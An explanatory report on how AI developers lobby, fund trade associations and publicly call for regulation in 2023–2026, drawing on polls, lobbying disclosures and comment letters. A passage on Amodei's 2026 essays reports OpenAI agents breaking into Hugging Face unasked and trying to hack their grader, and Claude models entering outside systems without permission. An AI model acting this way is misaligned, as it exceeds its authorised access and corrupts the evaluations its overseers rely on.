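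Of these polls, Gallup-SCSP comes closest to asking directly about companies' role in AI law. It asked who should create the rules for private companies that develop AI. The US government was the choice of 54%, while 53% chose companies working together on a shared set of rules. Only 16% thought each company should be able to write its own. The shares total more than 100%, so some people must have chosen more than one answer, and many may want an industry standard backed by law.

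The public does not reject industry rules outright, but people were much firmer about who should check them. Seventy-two percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% the companies themselves. The White House commitment of September 2026 left audits to the companies' own boards, so it lacked the independent checks that most people wanted.

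Fox also asked who should have a great deal of responsibility, and 54% said the tech industry and 51% the federal government, a difference within the poll's three-point margin of error. This question is harder to interpret because "responsibility" might mean the right to decide the rules or the duty to behave well and take the blame when something goes wrong.

The pollsters did not ask whether companies should lobby on AI bills, suggest wording to legislators or pay for campaigns. A company that cites these polls as a mandate for its own proposal overstates what respondents said.

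### What a stand costs or earns with customers

In Stanford's 2026 survey, more than 60% of respondents said they had at some point cut or stopped their spending on a product because they disagreed with the company's position, about twice the rate in 2018. Both figures depend on people's memory and honesty, and a brief cutback counts the same as a permanent boycott. The increase is more informative than the level, since people presumably exaggerated in 2018 as well.

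Researchers can measure the cost using share prices instead of surveys. In *How Corporate Activism Affects Firm Value*, Bhagwat, Warren and colleagues (2020) studied 293 occasions between January 2011 and October 2016 on which 149 US firms publicly took one side of a partisan issue, as when Amazon removed Confederate flag merchandise. They measured the change in each firm's stock market value over the five days around the event, leaving out events that coincided with other news, such as an earnings report.

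The researchers then compared each stand with the politics of the firm's customers, employees and lawmakers. More than 1,400 adults rated events on a scale from very liberal to very conservative, and another 375 people helped classify each firm's typical customers. The researchers judged employees' politics from political donations, and lawmakers' politics from the make-up of the legislature in the firm's home state.

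On average, investors reacted badly when companies took a stand. When a stand clashed strongly with the views of customers, employees and state lawmakers, the share price fell by about 2%. When it closely matched the views of all three groups, the price rose by almost 1%. Sales grew by as much as 8% in the next quarter after a well-aligned stand, and fell by 4% after one that diverged from all three groups, according to the University of Oregon's *Study shows corporate activism can help, or hurt, the bottom line*.

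For a company worth $100 billion, that is a loss of $2 billion or a gain of $1 billion. If the share price were all that mattered, the company should speak only when it was more than two-thirds sure that its audience agreed. The sales results call for more caution, because a firm that understands its customers well enough to pick a popular cause might have grown faster anyway.

By contrast, *CEO Activism and Firm Value* (Mkrtchyan, Sandvik and Zhu, 2024) found that markets react positively, on average, when chief executives take public stances on social and political issues. Bhagwat and colleagues found that investors reacted worse when the chief executive was the one speaking, so the different events the two studies cover don't obviously explain the disagreement. A better explanation may be that chief executives mostly speak when their audience already agrees, since Mkrtchyan and colleagues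 also found that activism depends on how well an executive's ideology matches that of investors, employees and customers. In that case, the average reaction could be positive even though a badly judged stand still costs money.

Neither result transfers directly to AI regulation. Bhagwat and colleagues chose issues that divided Democrats from Republicans, and their events ended in 2016. Support for AI safety rules is high in both parties, so a developer that calls for such rules in general terms runs little risk of offending its customers. Retaliation by politicians is a bigger risk. Georgia's legislature took away a $40 million tax break from Delta after the airline ended a discount for National Rifle Association members. An AI developer that defends state AI laws is opposing a president who wants to override them, and it may also want to sell to the federal government.

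Bhagwat and colleagues found that the share price didn't suffer if the company explained how its stand was good for business, or if it acted together with other companies. Both are awkward for large AI developers, because either would strengthen the suspicion that they want regulation to entrench themselves.

Staying silent can also hurt a company. Bhagwat told TCU Magazine, in *High-stakes Stances*, that consumers notice when a firm stays silent while its competitors take a stand. If that holds for AI, each developer that endorses a bill makes it a little harder for the others to avoid taking a position. But much of the industry's revenue comes from businesses, and a poll of adults is weak evidence of what a bank wants from its software supplier.

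### Employees

AI developers depend heavily on a fairly small number of researchers, who could easily find work at a rival. That should give staff more influence than customers, since each customer matters little individually. An opinion article in Forbes (2024) argues that companies in general often make political statements because their employees pressure them to.

In September 2024, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting SB 1047, the California bill on very expensive AI models, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks. Among other things, the bill would have protected employees who reported such risks.

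The current OpenAI, Google and Meta employees who signed the statement publicly contradicted their employers, which all opposed the bill. Because doing so was risky, their signatures are good evidence of what they believed. The statement is much weaker evidence of what AI workers believed as a group, because 120 people are a tiny fraction of the four companies' staff and some of the signatories had already left.

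The statement doesn't seem to have changed any company's position. It came after both houses of the legislature had passed the bill and before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Employees may have had more effect on the text of SB 1047 a few months earlier. In June 2024, workers at OpenAI and Google published a letter asking for better protection for people who warn about AI risks. Shortly afterwards, a California Assembly committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections in the bill, and the bill's protections became broader, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

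Even so, the evidence that the letter persuaded the committee is circumstantial. At about the same time, OpenAI disbanded a safety group, and the news site Vox reported that the company had made departing staff promise not to criticise it or else give up stock options worth up to millions of dollars. Either of these might have persuaded the committee without the letter. If the letter did work, it influenced legislators rather than the company. Employees who can't change their company's position on a bill can appeal to legislators directly, and they have inside knowledge that most advocacy groups lack.

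### Investors

Shareholders of a listed company can put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. They might ask the board to report on the risks of the company's AI products, or to disclose what it spends on lobbying and which trade associations it funds. These votes are usually advisory, but a board that ignores strong support for a proposal risks opposition at the next election of directors. In principle, shareholders could also use proposals to find out which side the company took when it lobbied, which US lobbying reports leave out.

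Shareholder pressure has been weakening. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Tonello, 2026) reports that shareholders again filed fewer proposals in 2026 and that the number of activist campaigns fell sharply. It also describes procedural changes that season, so fewer filings do not necessarily mean that investors care less.

Small investors do seem to care less about one of the traditional causes, the environment. In autumn 2025 the Hoover Institution and Stanford's business school surveyed 2,653 people with money in the stock market. Concern about how companies handle environmental matters had fallen in every age group, while concern about social issues was flat. AI regulation is a different subject, but these results give no sign that public support for shareholder campaigns is growing.

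Shareholder votes gave ordinary investors little influence over the most important companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares during the 2026 season, so ordinary investors had no shareholder meeting to attend. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can defeat any proposal alone. Large private investors can speak to chief executives directly, and some may well have views on AI bills, but those conversations leave no public record.

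### Pressure through legislators

Public opinion can also change a company's position even if no customer, employee or shareholder complains. The developer in the earlier example should oppose both the strict law and the milder one while the strict law has less than a 30% chance of passing. If its lobbyists conclude from polls like Fox's that nervous legislators have raised that chance from 25% to 40%, the developer should start supporting the milder law.

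This may well be how opinion matters most for AI, because far more people favour rules than oppose them and politicians read polls. It is also very hard to observe. Fox published its poll on 28 May 2026, OpenAI released its blueprint for regulation five days later, and Anthropic released its own on 10 June. These dates are weak evidence that the poll influenced the companies, because companies don't write long policy documents in five days and earlier polls had already shown much the same thing. Better evidence would be an internal memo that cited public opinion, or a company that changed its position after a campaign against it while a similar company that faced no campaign did not.

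Public opinion probably affects companies' general statements more than their bargaining over details. If only 39% of Americans had noticed how businesses responded to recent changes in federal policy, far fewer will ever learn that a developer asked a state senator to change a definition. A company can therefore satisfy most of the public by calling for regulation, and it has more freedom when negotiating a bill's wording.

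## Public calls for AI regulation and what they ask for

AI companies that call for regulation may want a licence that the government can refuse, or only a duty to publish a report. Since 2023, the leading developers have asked for both, and some have switched from one request to the other.

### The first calls and the turn to speed

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards, and independent auditors would check compliance. Nine days later Microsoft published *Governing AI*, which proposed licensing highly capable models and the data centres used to train them. Congress had no licensing bill close to a vote, so the two companies took little risk by asking for one.

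In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to protect their models' weights from theft, to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and to test new models before release, partly with outside experts. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them. President Biden issued an executive order on AI that October, and in 2024 Google welcomed both the order and the commitments in its *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*.

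In 2025, debate in Washington shifted toward speed and competition with China. President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order soon after returning to office, and the federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* was titled "Winning the Race". That May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval to release powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead, though he had asked for roughly that two years earlier. He may have changed his mind, but Congress had also become less likely to pass anything strict, which can be enough to make a company stop supporting a compromise.

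In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei argued that alarm about AI had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in exaggerated language, and that people had then gone too far the other way just as the real danger grew, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). His requests were still modest. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* lists export controls on chips, safety research and transparency rules.

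### The calls of 2026

Three developers published plans for federal regulation in June 2026: OpenAI on the 2nd, Anthropic on the 10th and Google on the 25th. Anthropic now wanted the government to have some way to block or deter dangerous releases. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department's action was improvised, whereas Anthropic had asked for a legal power with safeguards.

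Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons, both from that summer. First, AI had begun to advance much faster because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the system grading them.

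The attack did little damage. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that such behaviour can happen, but the timing and the amount of damage are his guesses. He also said that other companies, including Anthropic, had experienced similar but less severe incidents. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission, and Meta has also disclosed an incident.

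Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can watch how it trains its models as well as test the finished ones. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
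3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, but on 14 September Trump called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy". ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance was also cautious and that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to the White House. Trump's opposition made a law less likely, so companies that asked for one were less likely to end up bound by it. But it also made asking politically riskier, above all for Amodei, whom many of Trump's supporters already disliked.

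Two weeks later Trump hosted the same companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The signatories agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The accord therefore includes outside checks, although Görgen's criticism suggested that boards would do the auditing alone. But it creates no legal duty, and Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define how much oversight they get.

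Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump ally David Sacks treated it as a completed job. The text allows for later "laws or regulations" but does not guarantee any. Basu also notes that, on the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, and an internal team offers little protection if executives can ignore it.

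In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a law. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and include broader measures to pace the frontier. By then, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. The speed limit is the largest change from the June framework, which treated automated research as a risk to test for but did not limit the pace of development.

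### How five companies want governments to regulate them

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It bases Meta's position on Mark Zuckerberg's essay *The Future Is for Everyone* and Microsoft's on the company's 2023 blueprint, which may no longer reflect what Microsoft wants. The June 2026 plans from the other three companies are much more detailed.

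| Company | Who tests models | Can the government block a release? | Who audits | What developers disclose | What the company leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The developer, then an outside evaluator | Possibly, for specified failings | An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer | Safety framework, system cards and six-monthly risk reports; incidents go to the government within 15 days | Which agency enforces the rules, how large the fines are, and whether the agency must go to court |
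| OpenAI | The developer, then the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No | A third party that the developer hires every year | Safety framework, transparency reports, incidents, and CAISI's findings with the developer's response | What "severe risk" means, how long CAISI has, and what the penalties are |
| Google | The developer, which vouches for its own compliance to an industry-funded regulator | Google proposes no general power to do so | Professional audit firms, every year | Safety framework in public; audit reports only to the regulator | What happens after a false statement, and how many board seats the industry gets |
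| Meta | The government, while training is under way | No | Not mentioned in Zuckerberg's essay; outside auditors under the White House accord | Security incidents, through cooperation with law enforcement | Audits and public reporting |
| Microsoft (2023) | Outside testers, as part of licensing | Yes, by refusing a licence | No separate audit | Annual transparency reports and advance notice of large training runs | How to reconcile security with openness |

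OpenAI's position has changed the most. In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could take away a licence, but under the company's 2026 blueprint CAISI may only evaluate a model and recommend changes. The blueprint rules out letting CAISI halt a release. Pielemeier and colleagues write that OpenAI does not address this question, but they worked from other OpenAI documents, such as *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, in which the company asks for federal leadership on testing.

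The developers also disagree about who should see audit results. Anthropic wants the evaluator's review to be public. Google wants audit reports to be confidential, to protect trade secrets and keep attackers from learning about weaknesses. It also wants auditors to let companies respond to findings and plan corrections before the report is finished. Redaction could address most of the security problem. Without a public report, customers and legislators would have to trust the regulator to read the audit carefully.

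#### Google's industry-funded regulator

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. (Pielemeier and colleagues call it the Federal AI Regulation Organization, which makes it sound like a government agency.) FARO would be a private body funded by the industry and supervised by a federal department, for which Google suggests Commerce, Treasury or Energy. Its board would include industry representatives and independent directors, and it could pay market salaries, which would help it hire people who understand frontier models.

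A company would become a member by developing a frontier model, at first defined as one that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It would publish a safety framework and, before releasing a materially new model, attest to FARO that it had followed the framework. An audit firm would check this once a year. The audits would initially be "procedural", meaning they would test whether the company followed its own rules, not whether the rules were any good. If a framework called for one day of testing whether a model could help with biological weapons, a company that tested for one day would pass. Google expects substantive audits to follow once FARO has adopted technical standards.

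Google's examples of similar bodies differ greatly in power. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority writes binding rules for US stockbrokers, who generally have to belong to it, and it can fine them or bar them from the business. Doctors do not have to join the American Medical Association, which Google also cites, and state boards license doctors without it. A FARO modelled on the stockbrokers' body could be a serious regulator, especially since the supervising agency would have the final say over its rules, while one modelled on the doctors' body would be closer to a trade association. Google has not settled which kind it is proposing. The white paper describes an "audit regime", but Google's president of global affairs called the audits "voluntary" when announcing the paper in Walker (2026), *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

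#### Meta's case against review before release

Zuckerberg argues that the United States could lose its lead in AI if a release is delayed "even by a month". He proposes that companies provide the government with partly trained models and technical staff while training continues, so that officials can study a model's dangers without delaying its release.

Early access is a good idea, and it could give agencies time to prepare defences. But the last stages of training, and the tools developers add afterwards, can add a lot to a model's abilities, so early testing can't fully replace a test of the finished model.

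The argument about delay is also weaker than it looks. If every review took a month, US models would be released a month later, but the delay would not grow with each new model, because a developer can train the next model while officials review the last one. The delay could still matter if the American lead were very short, or if reviews regularly ran over time.

Meta softened its position when it signed the accord. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), Zuckerberg spoke of "multiple layers" of oversight, including outside auditors, and said companies would do more in the future. He did not say that the government should review models before release.

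### OpenAI's blueprint, phrase by phrase

Legislators can enact a proposal more or less as written if it states who must do what, which body enforces the duty, and what happens to a company that doesn't comply. OpenAI's blueprint is convenient to test against these criteria because the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published a commentary on each of the blueprint's provisions.

- "Employees should be protected from retaliation when reporting credible concerns." Congress could enact this quickly. IST points to models in US financial law and in California's SB 53 that already specify where a whistleblower can complain and who has to prove what. OpenAI's wording does need a definition of "severe risks", one of the things employees could report.
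- "Large frontier developers should annually retain an independent third party" to audit them. This has a clear duty and a schedule. It lacks a definition of "large", which Congress could copy from a state law, and a supply of qualified auditors, which it could not copy from anywhere. IST suggests that government staff could do the work, since there are only about five frontier developers.
- "Companies should report critical safety incidents involving deployed models." Here there is a duty but no deadline, no named recipient and no definition of an incident. The definition could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.
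- "Companies should face enforceable consequences" for breaking the rules. This names no penalty, no amount and no enforcer. Congress would have to write the whole provision.
- Liability law "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". This tells Congress what to avoid. It creates no duty, and it leaves open whether a developer that followed the rules could use that as evidence of due care in court.

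The most important provision is the mandatory evaluation by CAISI before release. OpenAI says CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments", and that if CAISI misses its deadline, "developers should be permitted to deploy without penalty". The blueprint is less clear about what happens when a company breaks the law. IST notes that the evaluation would also be weakest when CAISI had the most work. A bill then under discussion in the House implied a budget of about $100 million a year, and IST expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts whom the developers can pay far more.

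OpenAI said it was offering guiding principles and expected others to work out the details, which is reasonable for a policy paper. But this risks Congress enacting the easy parts first. Congress could override state laws with one clause, whereas methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement do not yet exist.

Anthropic's framework does better on some of these points. It defines four types of critical incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and sets a deadline for reporting them and civil penalties for failing to. But it never says which agency it means by "Agency." Under one of its options for blocking models, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk, so it could not block a model that the developer and a properly qualified evaluator had both wrongly judged safe enough.

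### Whether companies are choosing their own rules

Amba Kak, who advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI and now helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours regulation, thinks companies call for regulation as a fallback. In Kak's view, public fear of AI has made it impossible for chief executives to oppose every rule, so their next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat". OpenAI and Google released their plans after several state laws, which fits this explanation. The timing would also fit if the companies were sincerely responding to new dangers, so it doesn't establish that Kak is right about their motives.

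OpenAI replies in the blueprint that democratic governments must ultimately decide the rules and that no company should set the pace of AI alone. IST agrees with the principle but points out that it requires officials who can develop policy themselves. A legislature that merely ratified a company's proposal would not satisfy the principle.

Kak's criticism is most convincing about measurement. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would work with the developers to decide how to measure recursive self-improvement, and would rely on figures they supply. Whoever designs that test largely decides which models count as dangerous, whatever Congress writes. The developers have most of the expertise, so excluding them would be foolish. IST proposes that CAISI take their advice, publish its methods, have outsiders check them, and make the final decision itself.

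Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei on similar grounds. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change companies' incentives, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He also observes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic would keep its lead if all developers slowed down equally.

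That is an advantage for Anthropic, but it would also give Altman and Musk a reason to reject the plan, and they welcomed it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants pacing. Welcoming a proposal is easy, so their welcome is only modest evidence against Karpf's suspicion. Amodei answers that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check how much revenue it gave up, but they will find it easier to check whether the embedded evaluators get the access he promised, provided the evaluators are free to report what they find.

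Other critics think that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that AI already does. OpenAI's blueprint covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, recursive self-improvement and loss of control, but leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. IST calls this omission both defensible and convenient. Catastrophes have the highest stakes, but most AI regulation addresses the other harms, which impose continuing costs on companies that sell AI products. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) criticises Google on similar grounds.

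The companies have partial answers to these calls. OpenAI would leave children's safety, energy and the environment to the states. Anthropic published a proposal on workers and the economy alongside its framework. Google devotes much of its white paper to everyday uses of AI. Some of its suggestions are specific enough to become law, such as requiring chatbots to tell children that they are not sentient and banning game-like rewards that keep children using the chatbots.

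Google's answer shows that a company can discuss both kinds of harm at once, but it also lends some support to Gondwe's criticism. Google wants existing law to handle most everyday uses, and it treats training AI on public data as fair use under copyright law. Many writers and artists dispute that view, which saves Google a great deal of money.

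## Lobbying, comment letters and trade associations

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published their plans in June 2026, but it is harder to find out what their lobbyists tell legislators in private or what the associations they fund ask for. US law requires companies to report some of this lobbying, and companies reveal more in letters to federal agencies.

### What a lobbying report discloses

Each quarter, a company reports to Congress its total spending on federal lobbying, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It groups the work under broad subjects such as copyright or defence, and for each subject it lists the bills, the government bodies contacted and the lobbyists. Outside lobbying firms file a separate report for each client.

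Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying between April and June 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. The money covered work on more than a dozen bills, and the total does not show how much went to any one of them, such as the AI OVERWATCH Act. An even split would be roughly $150,000 a bill, but Anthropic could have spent most of the money on two bills and little on the rest.

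Anthropic's lobbying report lists the bill but doesn't give the company's position on it. The report includes the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, among the bodies Anthropic contacted, but the company doesn't have to name the officials or say which bill they discussed. The report would look the same whether a lobbyist sent a committee aide a new definition that the aide pasted into the bill or the two only had a casual conversation. Public statements by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, are more informative. He has called for export controls on chips, so Anthropic probably wanted Congress to keep or tighten them.

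Chief executives rarely appear in these reports because the law counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their work for a client on lobbying, and few chief executives do. Jensen Huang of Nvidia met President Trump several times in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and the president relaxed and then lifted a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia's lobbying budget rose from $640,000 to $4.9 million at about the same time, but the meetings may well have mattered more.

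### How much the companies spend

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). According to the Project On Government Oversight, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 23% from the previous quarter and 61% from a year earlier.

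The two figures may not be comparable. If $7.5 million was a 23% increase, the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but The Next Web's figures for that quarter add up to only $4.42 million. The difference may come from double counting. A company's own total must include what it pays outside lobbying firms, so adding the firms' reports to the company's counts those payments twice. The growth rate is more reliable than the total, provided the project counted the same way each time.

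The table shows earlier quarters. The 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The early 2026 figures come from Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists*, and the latest figures come from The Next Web.

| Company | July–September 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
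|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Anthropic | $1.0 million | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $0.92 million | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Meta's lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026 was almost the same as a year earlier. Most of the growth has come from companies that barely lobbied until recently. OpenAI started lobbying in 2023 and increased its spending from $260,000 that year to $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz increased its spending from $950,000 to $1.7 million over the same two years. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It spent about $3.6 million in the first half of 2026, which Axios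 notes was more than in all of 2025.

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the second quarter than either OpenAI or Nvidia, and it has publicly asked for binding rules, though its reports don't show how much of the money went toward that. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore exaggerated when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

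#### Lobbying on AI and lobbying by technology companies

Large technology companies lobby on many issues besides AI, and Meta may have spent a good part of its $5.9 million on bills about children and social media.

Other counts group lobbying by subject instead of by company. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, $37.2 million of it in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Yet the headline of another Bloomberg Government article, *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026), gives a smaller sum for the whole technology industry. The totals probably differ because the AI count includes clients from other industries, such as film studios worried about copyright, while the industry count includes work on tax and trade.

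Any figure for AI lobbying is partly guesswork. If a firm earns $100,000 from a client for work on AI, tax and tariffs, its lobbying report gives only the total, and the AI part could be $5,000 or $90,000. Counting the whole sum overstates AI lobbying, but counting only reports that mention AI misses work such as a company's effort to get power lines for its data centres. The problem is much smaller for OpenAI and Anthropic because nearly all their lobbying is connected to AI.

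Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together used 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Issue One's *Reeling from major lawsuit losses, Big Tech injects huge sums*. Thirty of these lobbyists worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies. A lobbyist with both Anthropic and Nvidia as clients could face a conflict over chip exports, on which the two companies disagree.

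### Comment letters

US federal agencies normally have to consider public comments on a draft rule, and they also ask for comments while still planning policy. A company's comment letter usually shows its position, which its lobbying report leaves out.

The largest collection of such letters on AI dates from early 2025, when the White House asked what should go into its AI Action Plan. It published 10,068 responses. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, examines 45 of them closely, including letters from 16 large technology companies, four venture capital investors and six industry associations. It also uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model to sort all the responses by type of sender and by outlook. The model assigned each letter up to two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" (wanting fast development and little regulation)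 or "safety advocate" (worried about catastrophic risks).

The technology companies agreed on American leadership and mostly wanted light regulation, but they differed on a good deal else:

- OpenAI asked the federal government to override state laws, warning of a "patchwork of regulations". Google wanted the same for state laws on frontier models.
- IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory audits by outsiders.
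- Meta opposed export controls on open model weights, arguing that they would help China. Anthropic wanted restrictions on the spread of powerful models.
- Anthropic wrote that if there was evidence of critical national security risks, the government should require developers to test for them. Carvão and colleagues found almost no other large company that put safety first.

These letters allow a rough check on whether companies take one position in public and another in writing to the government. OpenAI's letter is consistent with what Sam Altman told the Senate that May, when he argued against requiring approval before release, but not with his 2023 request for a licensing agency. OpenAI therefore seems to have changed its position both in public and in its lobbying, rather than saying one thing and lobbying for another. Anthropic's letter also resembles its public statements of the time.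 However, both companies knew that the letters would be public, and neither letter shows what the company's lobbyists said in meetings.

The working paper is less reliable on the gap between industry and everyone else. After discarding 485 responses as vague or off-topic, Carvão and colleagues were left with 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". But that last group included companies such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo, and every trade association, even any funded by Google. The classification of outlooks is also uncertain. In a trial, Gemini and an OpenAI model agreed on about 85% of them, but both could be wrong even where they agreed.

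#### Who supplies evidence

Some scholars worry that companies can capture a regulator by overwhelming it with technical material that nobody else can check or match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by counting the sources that commenters cited.

The researchers chose 40 federal requests for comment on AI, each of which had led to some government response. The requests came from ten agencies and drew 13,698 comments. Removing duplicates and comments shorter than two pages left 2,664, of which 709 came from businesses, the largest group. The researchers used a Gemini model to extract the citations and checked its output against documents they had labelled by hand. They then compared different kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

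In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, a trade association between six and seven, and a university or civil society group more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Based on these numbers, companies are not overwhelming regulators with research. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the capture theory, and note that the lack of citations is at odds with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

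Citations are a poor measure of information, though. A developer describing how its engineers test a model for dangerous abilities may have no source to cite and still tell the agency something that no university could. A technical report on a company's website could also count as just a website. The study doesn't measure whether regulators believed or used the information they received, so it can't show who had more influence.

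Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but they didn't find this. A group of 38 commenters, 5% of those in this part of the study, made 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses. An official worried about one-sided evidence should probably check who wrote the cited papers, whatever kind of organisation sent the letter.

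### How trade associations speak for their members

Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, and government sources at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies describe their experience and the associations make the legal case.

A trade association can oppose a bill while a member company stays silent or praises regulation in general. The company pays its dues, the association's staff agree on a position with the members' lobbyists, and the association sends the letter in its own name. If the bill fails, the member benefits without having signed the letter. The association's lobbying report gives one spending total and doesn't show what any member asked for.

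Several associations lobby on AI, and their memberships overlap. Membership changes over time, so the table lists companies that have belonged or contributed at some point.

| Association | Companies that have belonged | Usual position on AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | Amazon, Google, Meta | Opposes most state technology laws and often sues to stop them |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta | Prefers existing law and national rules to separate state laws |
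| Chamber of Progress | Amazon, Apple, Google | Calls itself centre-left; opposes many state AI bills |
| TechNet | Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Wants one federal standard; also lobbies in state capitals |
| AI Alliance | IBM and Meta (its founders), Intel | Promotes open models and opposes rules that would burden them |
| Business Software Alliance (BSA) | Adobe, IBM, Microsoft | Wants voluntary safeguards and one harmonised standard |

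Google has helped to fund NetChoice, CCIA, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, so a legislator who receives letters from all four objecting to a bill might overestimate how many separate parts of the industry oppose it.

Microsoft and BSA, a trade association, have taken conflicting positions on AI regulation. Microsoft's 2023 plan called for mandatory licensing of highly capable models. Carvão and colleagues report that BSA, which Microsoft helps to fund, told the White House in 2025 that it favoured voluntary accountability measures.

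This doesn't prove that Microsoft was insincere in 2023. Its own 2025 letter to the White House supported sector-specific rules based on existing law, so it had already moved closer to BSA's position. But the 2023 proposal was no longer a reliable guide to what Microsoft's money was supporting two years later.

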